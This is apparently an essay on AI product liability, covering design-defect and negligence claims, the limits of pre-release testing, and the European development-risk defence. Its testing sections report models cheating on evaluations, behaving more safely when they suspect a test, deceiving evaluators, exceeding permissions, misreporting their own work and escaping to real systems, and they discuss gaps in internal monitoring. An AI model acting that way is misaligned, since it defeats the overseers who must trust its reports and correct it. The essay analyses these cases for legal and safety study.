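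An earlier model is less convincing as a safer alternative when the new one can do much more. A new model that helps criminals find flaws in software, when its predecessor couldn't, is also more useful to the people who fix those flaws. A plaintiff who argues that the developer should have kept selling the predecessor comes close to arguing that nobody should sell models this capable. A court that agreed would be condemning a whole category of product, which American courts have rarely been willing to do. The *Restatement (Third)* leaves open the possibility of condemning a product that has no safer alternative, but Ramakrishnan notes that this applies only if the product's social value is low, which would rarely be true of a frontier model.

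A rival's model can show that safer behaviour was possible at the time. But a developer usually can't copy a competitor's weights the way a carmaker can buy the airbag inflator its competitors use, and it may not know how the competitor trained them. The rival's model may also be safer for a reason that customers would dislike, such as refusing most medical questions. The rival's published training method would be better evidence than its model, especially if an expert had tried the method on the defendant's model.

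Filters and system prompts are the easiest alternative designs to prove. Programmers can add a filter without retraining the model, run it on stored conversations, and count what it blocks. If a filter stops 80 of every 100 dangerous answers, a jury can weigh that benefit against the harmless answers it also stops. The system prompt that OpenAI rewrote on a Sunday night could also be an alternative design, though many courts restrict how plaintiffs may use repairs made after an injury. But a filter catches only what its makers can describe or give examples of, and flattery that builds up over a long conversation is hard to describe. Someone who downloads open weights can also leave the filter out.

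Plaintiffs will therefore probably concentrate on prompts, filters and recent updates. They have little reason to challenge the long training runs that gave the model its abilities, because nobody can show the court a safer version of those runs at reasonable cost. This approach would suit most of the chatbot cases, but it would leave product liability weakest where the danger comes from a model's general abilities.

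### Judging designs or procedures

Ramakrishnan thinks the word "design" could direct jurors to the wrong facts. Suppose the system prompt is faultless, but the model has a hidden tendency that more testing would have revealed. He argues that telling the jury to consider the cost of an alternative design would confuse them or, at best, be a roundabout way of asking how much testing was enough, a question negligence law addresses directly.

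Some failures do not involve the model's design. A developer's employees may overlook signs that a customer is planning an attack, or the developer may give a dangerous unreleased model to someone plainly unfit to handle it. In other cases, the design and the developer's procedures depend on each other. If software flags suspicious use and people review the flags, how much they need to review depends on how good the software is.

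Ramakrishnan also describes a developer that uses a separate internal model to monitor all its other models for misuse. The monitor never interacts with them and misses an attack on critical infrastructure. Under product liability, the court would have to decide whether the monitor was a component of something the developer had sold. Ramakrishnan thinks it undesirable for liability to depend on such a technical detail, and liability for negligence would not depend on it.

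Sharkey had already answered a similar objection from Bryan Choi in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she says that choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing could all support a product liability claim. She also recalls the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about recommendation algorithms, where Google's lawyer said that defamation claims did not worry her but product liability claims over "design choices" did. At least one large company therefore takes seriously the possibility that courts will treat choices about an algorithm as design.

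Ramakrishnan accepts that developers' choices can be evidence of a design defect, but objects that the framework will sometimes distort their significance. Different facts about the GPT-4o update support Sharkey and Ramakrishnan. Sharkey's approach fits the extra reward well because it changed the model, and the restored version supplies the alternative design. But OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update despite some testers' doubts. Those facts are evidence about OpenAI's care, but they did not make the model more sycophantic. They matter to a design claim mainly because they help show that OpenAI could have discovered the risk.

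Plaintiffs can often bring both claims, as the Raine family has, but Ramakrishnan argues that the choice of framework can still matter because one jury hears all the evidence together, and its view of the design may affect its view of everything else. Courts sometimes require the two findings to be consistent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court said that a jury could not find the design of a Chevrolet Blazer free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A chatbot plaintiff who can't prove a safer design might lose a good negligence claim for the same reason. She would do better to base that claim on careless testing or release, which *Lambert* covers less clearly. A judge could also tell jurors that a developer may have been careless in releasing an acceptable design.

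*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests connecting the two inquiries by having courts use an AI system's observable characteristics as evidence about the people behind it. The system's safety architecture would be a proxy for the developer's standard of care. This could help a plaintiff who can examine a chatbot's safeguards but not the company's emails. It works less well for showing whether the developer tested the model, because a developer that tested thoroughly and missed a problem may release the same model as one that never tested.

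Sharkey's argument is stronger when the harm comes from a prompt, a filter or a reward, since people chose these and could have chosen differently, while Ramakrishnan's is stronger when it comes from poor testing, monitoring or decisions about access. A developer with careless staff should be liable even if its model is defensible, but a design claim is a poor way to establish that liability.

### What would settle the matter

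The cases against OpenAI could produce some of the missing rulings if they reach trial. A court would have to decide whether the choice of a reward is part of a model's design, and whether a safer model must already exist or the plaintiff can rely on one that nobody has trained. If victims had to train the safer model themselves, few could afford to sue. If an expert's opinion were enough, jurors would have to choose between two guesses about how retraining would have turned out. A workable compromise would be to let the plaintiff's expert fine-tune a copy of the defendant's model under court supervision and measure both the improvement and the side effects.

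A court could largely settle Geistfeld's problem by ruling on whether a published goal counts as a specification. The American Law Institute could address the question sooner in its AI project, though its text would not bind courts.

Technical progress could matter as much as court rulings. If engineers could reliably change one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model, the six side injuries in the example would mostly be avoided and the training would probably cost less. More designs would then count as defective, because a safer one would be available and cheap. Causation would be easier to prove if engineers had tools to find out why a model had encouraged a delusion, but the jury would still have to decide whether the fix was worth its cost.

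## What tests before release can and cannot show

A plaintiff who claims that a model's design was defective, or that its developer was careless, will want to see the tests the developer ran before release. The value of those tests as evidence depends on how the developer ran them and how well the results predict what the model does once people use it.

### From the first test to the release decision

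After training a chatbot that can also write and run programs, a developer usually runs capability tests first, which measure the most a model can do. These might include programming problems, hacking exercises on a closed network and questions about laboratory work. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, which let the developer compare the model with earlier ones. To test a dangerous ability, the developer often removes the model's safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

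Behavioural tests measure what the model tends to do. Testers might simulate conversations with a suicidal user, or give the model an office task and check whether it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work. They repeat each scenario many times because the model's answers vary from run to run.

In red-teaming, a group then plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards to obtain help that the model should refuse. Red-teamers can change tactics as they learn about the model, so they may find failures that a fixed benchmark would miss. But the results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The risk may still be high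 even if a red team finds nothing.

The developer may also bring in outside testers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found while using its models internally.

Finally, managers compare the results with the company's own thresholds. They can release the model, add safeguards, restrict access or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

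### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. The gap exists partly because many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can often pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test by using a shortcut that would not work in practice.

Even an accurate score may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Across more than 300,000 real medical interactions in another study, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

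Testers also can't anticipate every use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most assessments examine one model in isolation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and testing a single agent would have revealed little about how they would act together.

The testing gap has several causes. Not all of them make a model look safer than it is, and some are easier to fix than others.

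### Tests that are too easy

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

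METR had even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR's estimate for the model depends heavily on how those attempts are scored.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
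| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR judged from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. That conclusion was reasonable, but the trend is a poor guide to whether a model has jumped well ahead of it, which is what a safety test most needs to catch.

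Adding harder tasks can help for a while. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier tasks.

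Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because someone has to complete them, which can take months. METR can estimate the time instead, but then its scale depends partly on guesses. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about the human times. An error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is one blogger's work, though the code is public. If the analysis is right, METR's evidence about the trend is stronger than its evidence about any one model, including a model being considered for release.

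Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Scores that overstate a model

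Some evidence suggests that tests make models look more capable than they are. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that in October, agents working on their own completed an estimated 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By contrast, METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that it succeeds at about half of tasks that would take a person 11 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the difference is growing.

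The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and their lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. The averages also combine very different results. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. In March the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23%, so the real-world results are improving quickly too.

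Naam's argument is less reassuring about hacking than about some other dangers. Benchmarks favour tasks whose success a computer can check, and models do best at those. Breaking into a network is one such task, since the attacker either gets in or does not. A model could be a mediocre researcher and still be as good at hacking as its scores suggest.

### The software around the model

A test measures a model's weights together with a harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs its tools and controls what it can remember from earlier steps. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. The same model might solve nearly all of them with a harness that its developer built to manage its memory.

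The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is more useful for judging danger, because a determined user will look for software that gets the most out of the model. A developer that tests for hacking ability with a weak harness may conclude that its model is harmless when a customer with better software could do real damage. An old result can also become wrong as harnesses improve, even if the weights stay the same.

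Small changes in a test can also affect behaviour. METR believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions influences how often a model cheats. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues more generally that benchmark scores reflect quirks of the test environment as well as a model's ability, and it recommends adding long real-world tasks. In one such task, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money.

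These trials reveal problems that nobody would have put in a benchmark, but the trials are hard to repeat. If a model runs a shop badly once, the developer learns that this can happen but not how often. Real-world tests also put outsiders at some risk, so they are more suitable for testing how a model runs a shop than how it hacks.

### Short visits and redacted findings

Outside testers usually have little time. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR looked mainly at whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not assess whether it had particular tendencies to misbehave. A court told that independent experts had tested the model would need to ask what they tested it for.

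Outside testers' access also comes with conditions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But METR also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block some of its findings.

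Longer visits produce better evidence. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to study how it monitors its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any such removals.

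Anthropic let four METR researchers work inside the company for 11 weeks to check its August claim that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the researchers' best estimate that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Because the estimate is for October, it does not show that the August claim was wrong when Anthropic made it.

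Readers cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access still depends on each company's policies. In a lawsuit, a judge could order the developer to show such evidence to the plaintiff's experts in confidence, so a plaintiff might learn more than the public.

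One disadvantage of an 11-week study is that the developer may release a newer version of the model before the study ends. If METR had begun one when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it would have finished in late November. By then, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Its engineers had written that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues say that this has become more common.

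*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that models sometimes state, in their answers or their reasoning, that they seem to be in an evaluation. Such statements alone don't show that the test result is wrong. The paper also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested whether this kind of reasoning affects behaviour. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore make its behaviour look safer than it would otherwise be.

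Nobody knows how large this effect is across ordinary conversations, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in such experiments may not carry over to real use. Running the same test more often would not correct the error, because every repetition contains the same clues, but testers can make their scenarios more realistic or use records of real conversations. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, and concluded that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule out the worst possibilities.

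### Slow studies of people

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with the model's help. A model may answer virology questions correctly while a beginner who follows its advice still ruins every culture. Researchers can measure how much the model helps only by having people try the work in a laboratory.

Active Site, a research organisation, published the main randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that relied on the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The organisers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

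Among people with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

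These results suggest that models of that period helped novices less than their scores on biology questions implied. They are weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The percentages for the main sequence represent about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people with models had finished, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

The trial is also weak evidence about current models. It used models from mid-2025, the results came out about half a year later, and no comparable trial of a 2026 model had appeared by October. A developer deciding on a release this autumn therefore had to rely on written tests and expert judgement. Studies of emotional dependence on chatbots would take even longer if the harm takes months to develop. Researchers also could not ethically expose suicidal teenagers to a model to see whether it hurts them.

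### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Some failures are so rare that even a realistic test will probably miss them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

A model that fails in 3 of every 10,000 conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through a 10,000-conversation test without a failure. A clean result on that test therefore puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call the general shortcut the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

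If people then have 1.2 billion conversations with the model, the number of failures could be as high as

1.2 billion × 3/10,000 = 360,000

This is an upper limit. The true number could be zero, and 10,000 clean tests can't distinguish zero from the upper limit. If a chatbot fails once in ten million conversations, 10,000 tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. The developer would need 36 million clean tests to lower the upper limit to 100 failures.

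The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and ran each 100 times, it learned much more about those scenarios than about the ones it did not write. In the worst case, where the model either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3 in 100.

The limit is also valid only if the tests resemble real conversations. Developers often concentrate on dangerous subjects, which can make the limit too high. If all 10,000 tests concerned subjects that come up in 1% of real conversations, and the model never failed on anything else, the limit would be 3,600 failures. The limit can also be too low, because users raise subjects that no tester thought of.

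The graders must also catch every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 720,000. The model must behave in use as it did in the test, and stay the same afterwards.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the production systems of real organisations in three of 141,006 evaluation runs that people later reviewed, or about 2 in 100,000, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Someone who had read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had an 80% chance of missing all three. The runs were not independent, because the models got out through a partner's misconfigured test environment, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in a correctly configured one.

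### The release that OpenAI stopped

Tests are better at finding frequent problems than rare ones, and developers sometimes act on the results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its permissions without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

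OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference without a regulator ordering it to, which is good evidence that pre-release testing can be more than a formality. The tests covered subtle conduct, such as whether the model's reports on its own work were truthful. A plaintiff could argue that the decision suggests a developer can measure this kind of behaviour and delay a release. A rival that released a similar model without checking would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

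OpenAI's cancelled release is weaker evidence of how many problems tests miss. A developer can't announce problems it overlooked, so a list of cancelled releases can't show how often testing fails. The decision was also about release to users. In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain says that the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but describes the "extremely high bar" as the one for models it ships. An agent that exceeds its permissions can harm outsiders whether it is used internally or released.

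METR took some comfort from finding bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and the company had shared them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse conduct. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds few problems is therefore ambiguous unless the testers have some other reason to trust it.

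### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can learn more by releasing a model gradually. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. In 10,000 tests, the developer has a 1% chance of seeing one. If the developer first offers the chatbot to 1% of its users, and they have 12 million conversations, it should expect about 12 dangerous answers. If it notices and fixes the problem then, it avoids most of the roughly 1,200 dangerous answers expected if all its users had 1.2 billion conversations.

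Staged release reduces the number of victims but not to zero, because the first users are real people. They may also be unusual, since enthusiasts who volunteer to try a new model may have few conversations about suicide. A week is too short to reveal a delusion that grows over months. A developer also can't stage a release once it has posted the weights for anyone to copy.

Monitoring has to catch the failures when they happen. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and withdrew the update. Many failures are harder to see than flattery, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that measures taken after release have had limited effectiveness so far. Monitoring may be incomplete even inside a company. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that only about 75 to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models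 was eligible for monitoring. That estimate is for the system as of July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

Both measures suit harms that are small and frequent. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the first failure may be a catastrophe. A developer can reduce that risk by releasing the model first to people it trusts, as Anthropic did with its hacking model, but the developer then learns little about how criminals would use it.

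### How to measure the gap

To judge how well tests work, one has to compare what developers predicted with what later happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make the predictions. Researchers take real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. This covers situations that users actually bring, including many that no tester would have invented. The method is hardest to apply to agents with tools, because researchers may have to reconstruct the files and websites an earlier agent was using. It can also miss changes in how people use models as they become more capable.

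Suppose a developer uses this method and predicts 20 dangerous answers per million conversations. After release, an outside group checks a random million and finds 60. A count that high would be very unlikely if the prediction were right, so the prediction was too low by a factor of about three. A regulator or court could learn little about the next model from one such comparison, but after ten or twenty releases it would have some idea of how far to trust that developer's figures.

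For this to work, the developer would have to publish the prediction before release and define in advance what counts as a failure. The outside group would need to choose the sample and apply the same definition to it. Developers would also need a reason not to predict high rates just to be safe, perhaps a scoring system that counts overestimates as errors too. A developer may hesitate to publish any expected rate of harm, since a plaintiff could quote it. Naam complains that even data on ordinary work is uneven, because Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI.

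Published forecasts of model ability have already proved useful, mainly when they turned out to be wrong. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same researchers' test of that model, which produced a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The test had few tasks that the model could not do.

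Catastrophes are too rare to check predictions against, but near misses happen often enough. Developers could predict how often their agents will exceed their permissions or access a network they should not, and outsiders could compare those predictions with incident reports. Over several releases, this would show whether tests tend to miss the behavior that comes before a disaster, but not how likely the disaster is.

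## What the law does when testing could not have found the danger

Pre-release tests miss some dangers because they are too few, too easy or too unlike ordinary use. When one of these dangers injures someone, the developer is likely to argue that it could not have known about it. Whether that defense succeeds depends on what the law treats as knowable and how it treats a developer that made little effort to find the danger.

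### Foreseeability and the duty to test

A danger is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it beforehand. A defendant is not careless for ignoring a danger it had no reason to expect, and even a careless defendant does not pay for consequences too remote from what made its conduct careless. Foreseeability can also help create a duty of care. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient threatened to kill a particular woman and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that his therapists could be liable for failing to protect her.

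In failure-to-warn cases, a seller is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about, including those that reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products in proportion to the danger. In *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998), a case about breast implants, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a maker need not warn of risks that reasonable testing before sale could not have revealed.

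A court can find a company's testing inadequate even if other companies run the same tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio aboard, although tugs commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

The same comparison can decide whether a rare failure counts as knowable. Suppose a chatbot gives a lethal answer once in ten million conversations. With 30 million realistic test conversations, a developer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lethal answer. If software can run and grade each conversation for a cent, the test costs $300,000, and a large developer would have trouble justifying not running it. If a doctor has to read each conversation for $10, the test costs $300 million, and skipping it looks reasonable.

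### The European defence

Under European product liability law, the victim does not have to show that the danger was foreseeable, but the maker can sometimes avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. This development-risk defence first appeared in Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it particularly important for medicines, medical devices and other complex or innovative products.

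Britain's version of the defence excused a maker if producers of similar goods could not have been expected to find the defect. The European Commission took Britain to court because it thought that comparing a maker with its competitors came too close to negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice explained that the test is objective. It covers the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the industry usually does or what the maker actually knew. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply their statute any differently.

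According to Mondaq, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had illustrated accessibility with two imaginary studies. One came from an American university and appeared in an English-language international journal. The other appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria, so a European manufacturer could hardly be blamed for missing it.

A public paper showing how to expose a hidden tendency in a model is clearly accessible to a frontier developer, but a rival's confidential test results presumably are not, even if no better evidence exists. Because a few companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge about frontier models, secrecy could give each of them a stronger defence than the industry's combined knowledge would justify.

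In 2001 an English court held that the defence does not cover a danger that suppliers know about but cannot find. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags. The judge reasoned that suppliers who know of a risk and keep supplying do so at their own risk. A Dutch court had accepted the defence in 1999 in a case about a transfusion of HIV-infected blood, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation.

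If courts follow the English judgment, a developer that knows its chatbots sometimes encourage delusions could not use the defence merely because it had failed to find the conversation that would trigger one. Courts may have few other rulings to guide them. A study for the European Commission by Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, found that use of the defence was "still rather limited" in the early 2000s.

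The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the defence in Article 11 but also refers to the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027, researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous flaw in February, and the flaw injures someone in June. On the natural reading, the developer cannot rely on the state of scientific knowledge in January if it could still have updated the chatbot.

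Member states can remove the defence. The 1985 directive already gave them this option (European Commission, 2000). Finland and Luxembourg used it for all products, and Spain for food and medicines. Under the 2024 directive, states may keep such rules, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A country could probably argue that some kinds of AI system are such a category. If Finland keeps its rule, a Finnish victim of an undiscoverable flaw in a chatbot could win a claim that a German victim of the same flaw would lose.

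In most American states, the victim has to show that the seller knew or should have known of the danger, but in Europe the maker has to prove that nobody could have discovered it. If the evidence about what tests could have shown is poor, the victim therefore loses in those states but wins in Europe.

### Foreseeing that something will go wrong

These rules let a developer argue that it is not liable for a danger that no test could have revealed. The developer could not have fixed a flaw that nobody could find, and liability would not have led to a better test, although it might have led to a more cautious release.

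Rane would make it much harder for developers to argue that testing could not have found the danger. Developers know to "expect the unexpected", while ordinary people hear fluent language and assume a humanlike understanding behind it. Rane therefore argues that courts should treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable" and presume that it is less predictable than a person's unless the developer produces evidence to the contrary. One of Rane's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if Uber did not predict that particular error, anyone could have predicted that people would jaywalk.

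The law professor Anat Lior similarly regards alignment failures, in which a model does something its makers did not intend, as foreseeable as a class. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that this foreseeability may establish a duty of care but objects that it does not determine how to divide the blame when several people contributed. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The developer could not have foreseen that deal, but it could have foreseen that a negotiating agent might commit its user to something expensive. The user had also given the agent a vague instruction and left it to negotiate while he slept.

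The objection to such general descriptions is that almost anything fits them. If it is enough for a developer to foresee that its model might fail somehow, foreseeability no longer limits liability. The approach could also punish developers for honesty, because a developer that admits its tests are weak gives plaintiffs evidence against it. Courts could avoid that by asking what any reasonable developer would know from published research, regardless of what the defendant admitted.

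A sensible compromise is to ask what a careful developer would do, knowing that tests miss things. It could not work out from this which behaviour to train away, but it would have good reason to release a model gradually, watch how people use it, require confirmation before an agent spends money, and keep the ability to withdraw the model. A developer that took none of these precautions could be careless even if nobody could have predicted the failure that followed. If it took them all, it would have a good defence in negligence, and the victim would go without compensation.

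Weil objects that under negligence law, a victim may be unable to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. This objection is strongest for dangers that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

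But the cricket club won that case because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. Ramakrishnan is right that a court can condemn a release, but it would do so only if the remaining risk was unreasonably large. A court might accept the release of a very useful model with a small chance of doing something terrible. Weil's concern would then remain, because if the harm occurred, its victims would get nothing.

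Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that defence would be reckless, since a jury might punish a company for releasing something it admits it could not control. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, but that concerns the user's intentions, not ChatGPT's behaviour.

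### Would more testing have helped?

A victim who proves that the developer tested too little must still show that the missing test led to her injury. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace a harmful answer through a model's weights back to a test the developer never ran.

Suppose a developer should have run 10,000 test conversations about self-harm and ran none. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 such conversations, the test would have had about an 86% chance of finding the problem. The victim also has to show that the developer would have acted on the result. If there was an even chance of that, the probability that the test would have prevented her injury is

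86% × 50% = 43%

This falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court normally applies, so she loses. If the chance that the developer would have acted is 90%, the figure is about 78% and she wins. If the failure happens once in ten million conversations, the test would almost certainly have missed it, and she loses whatever the developer would have done.

Ramakrishnan replies by citing cases in which courts relaxed this burden, such as *Zuchowicz* and those about missing warnings. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy could not tell which company had made it, and California's supreme court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make them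 more lenient about the victim's proof of causation.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be the most useful of his cases for a skipped test. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so. Nobody saw what happened, but a lifeguard would have been there to see it as well as to attempt a rescue. California's supreme court therefore made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. Similarly, a developer that skips a test removes a chance to prevent the harm and the best evidence of whether the test would have worked.

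These cases help most when the skipped test would have looked for the kind of harm that occurred. Skipping a test for biological weapons does little to raise the risk that a chatbot will encourage a delusion. The cases should not help much when a failure is so rare that the proper test would have missed it, because skipping the test then made almost no difference. Ramakrishnan's examples show that courts can rule this way, but not that they always do.

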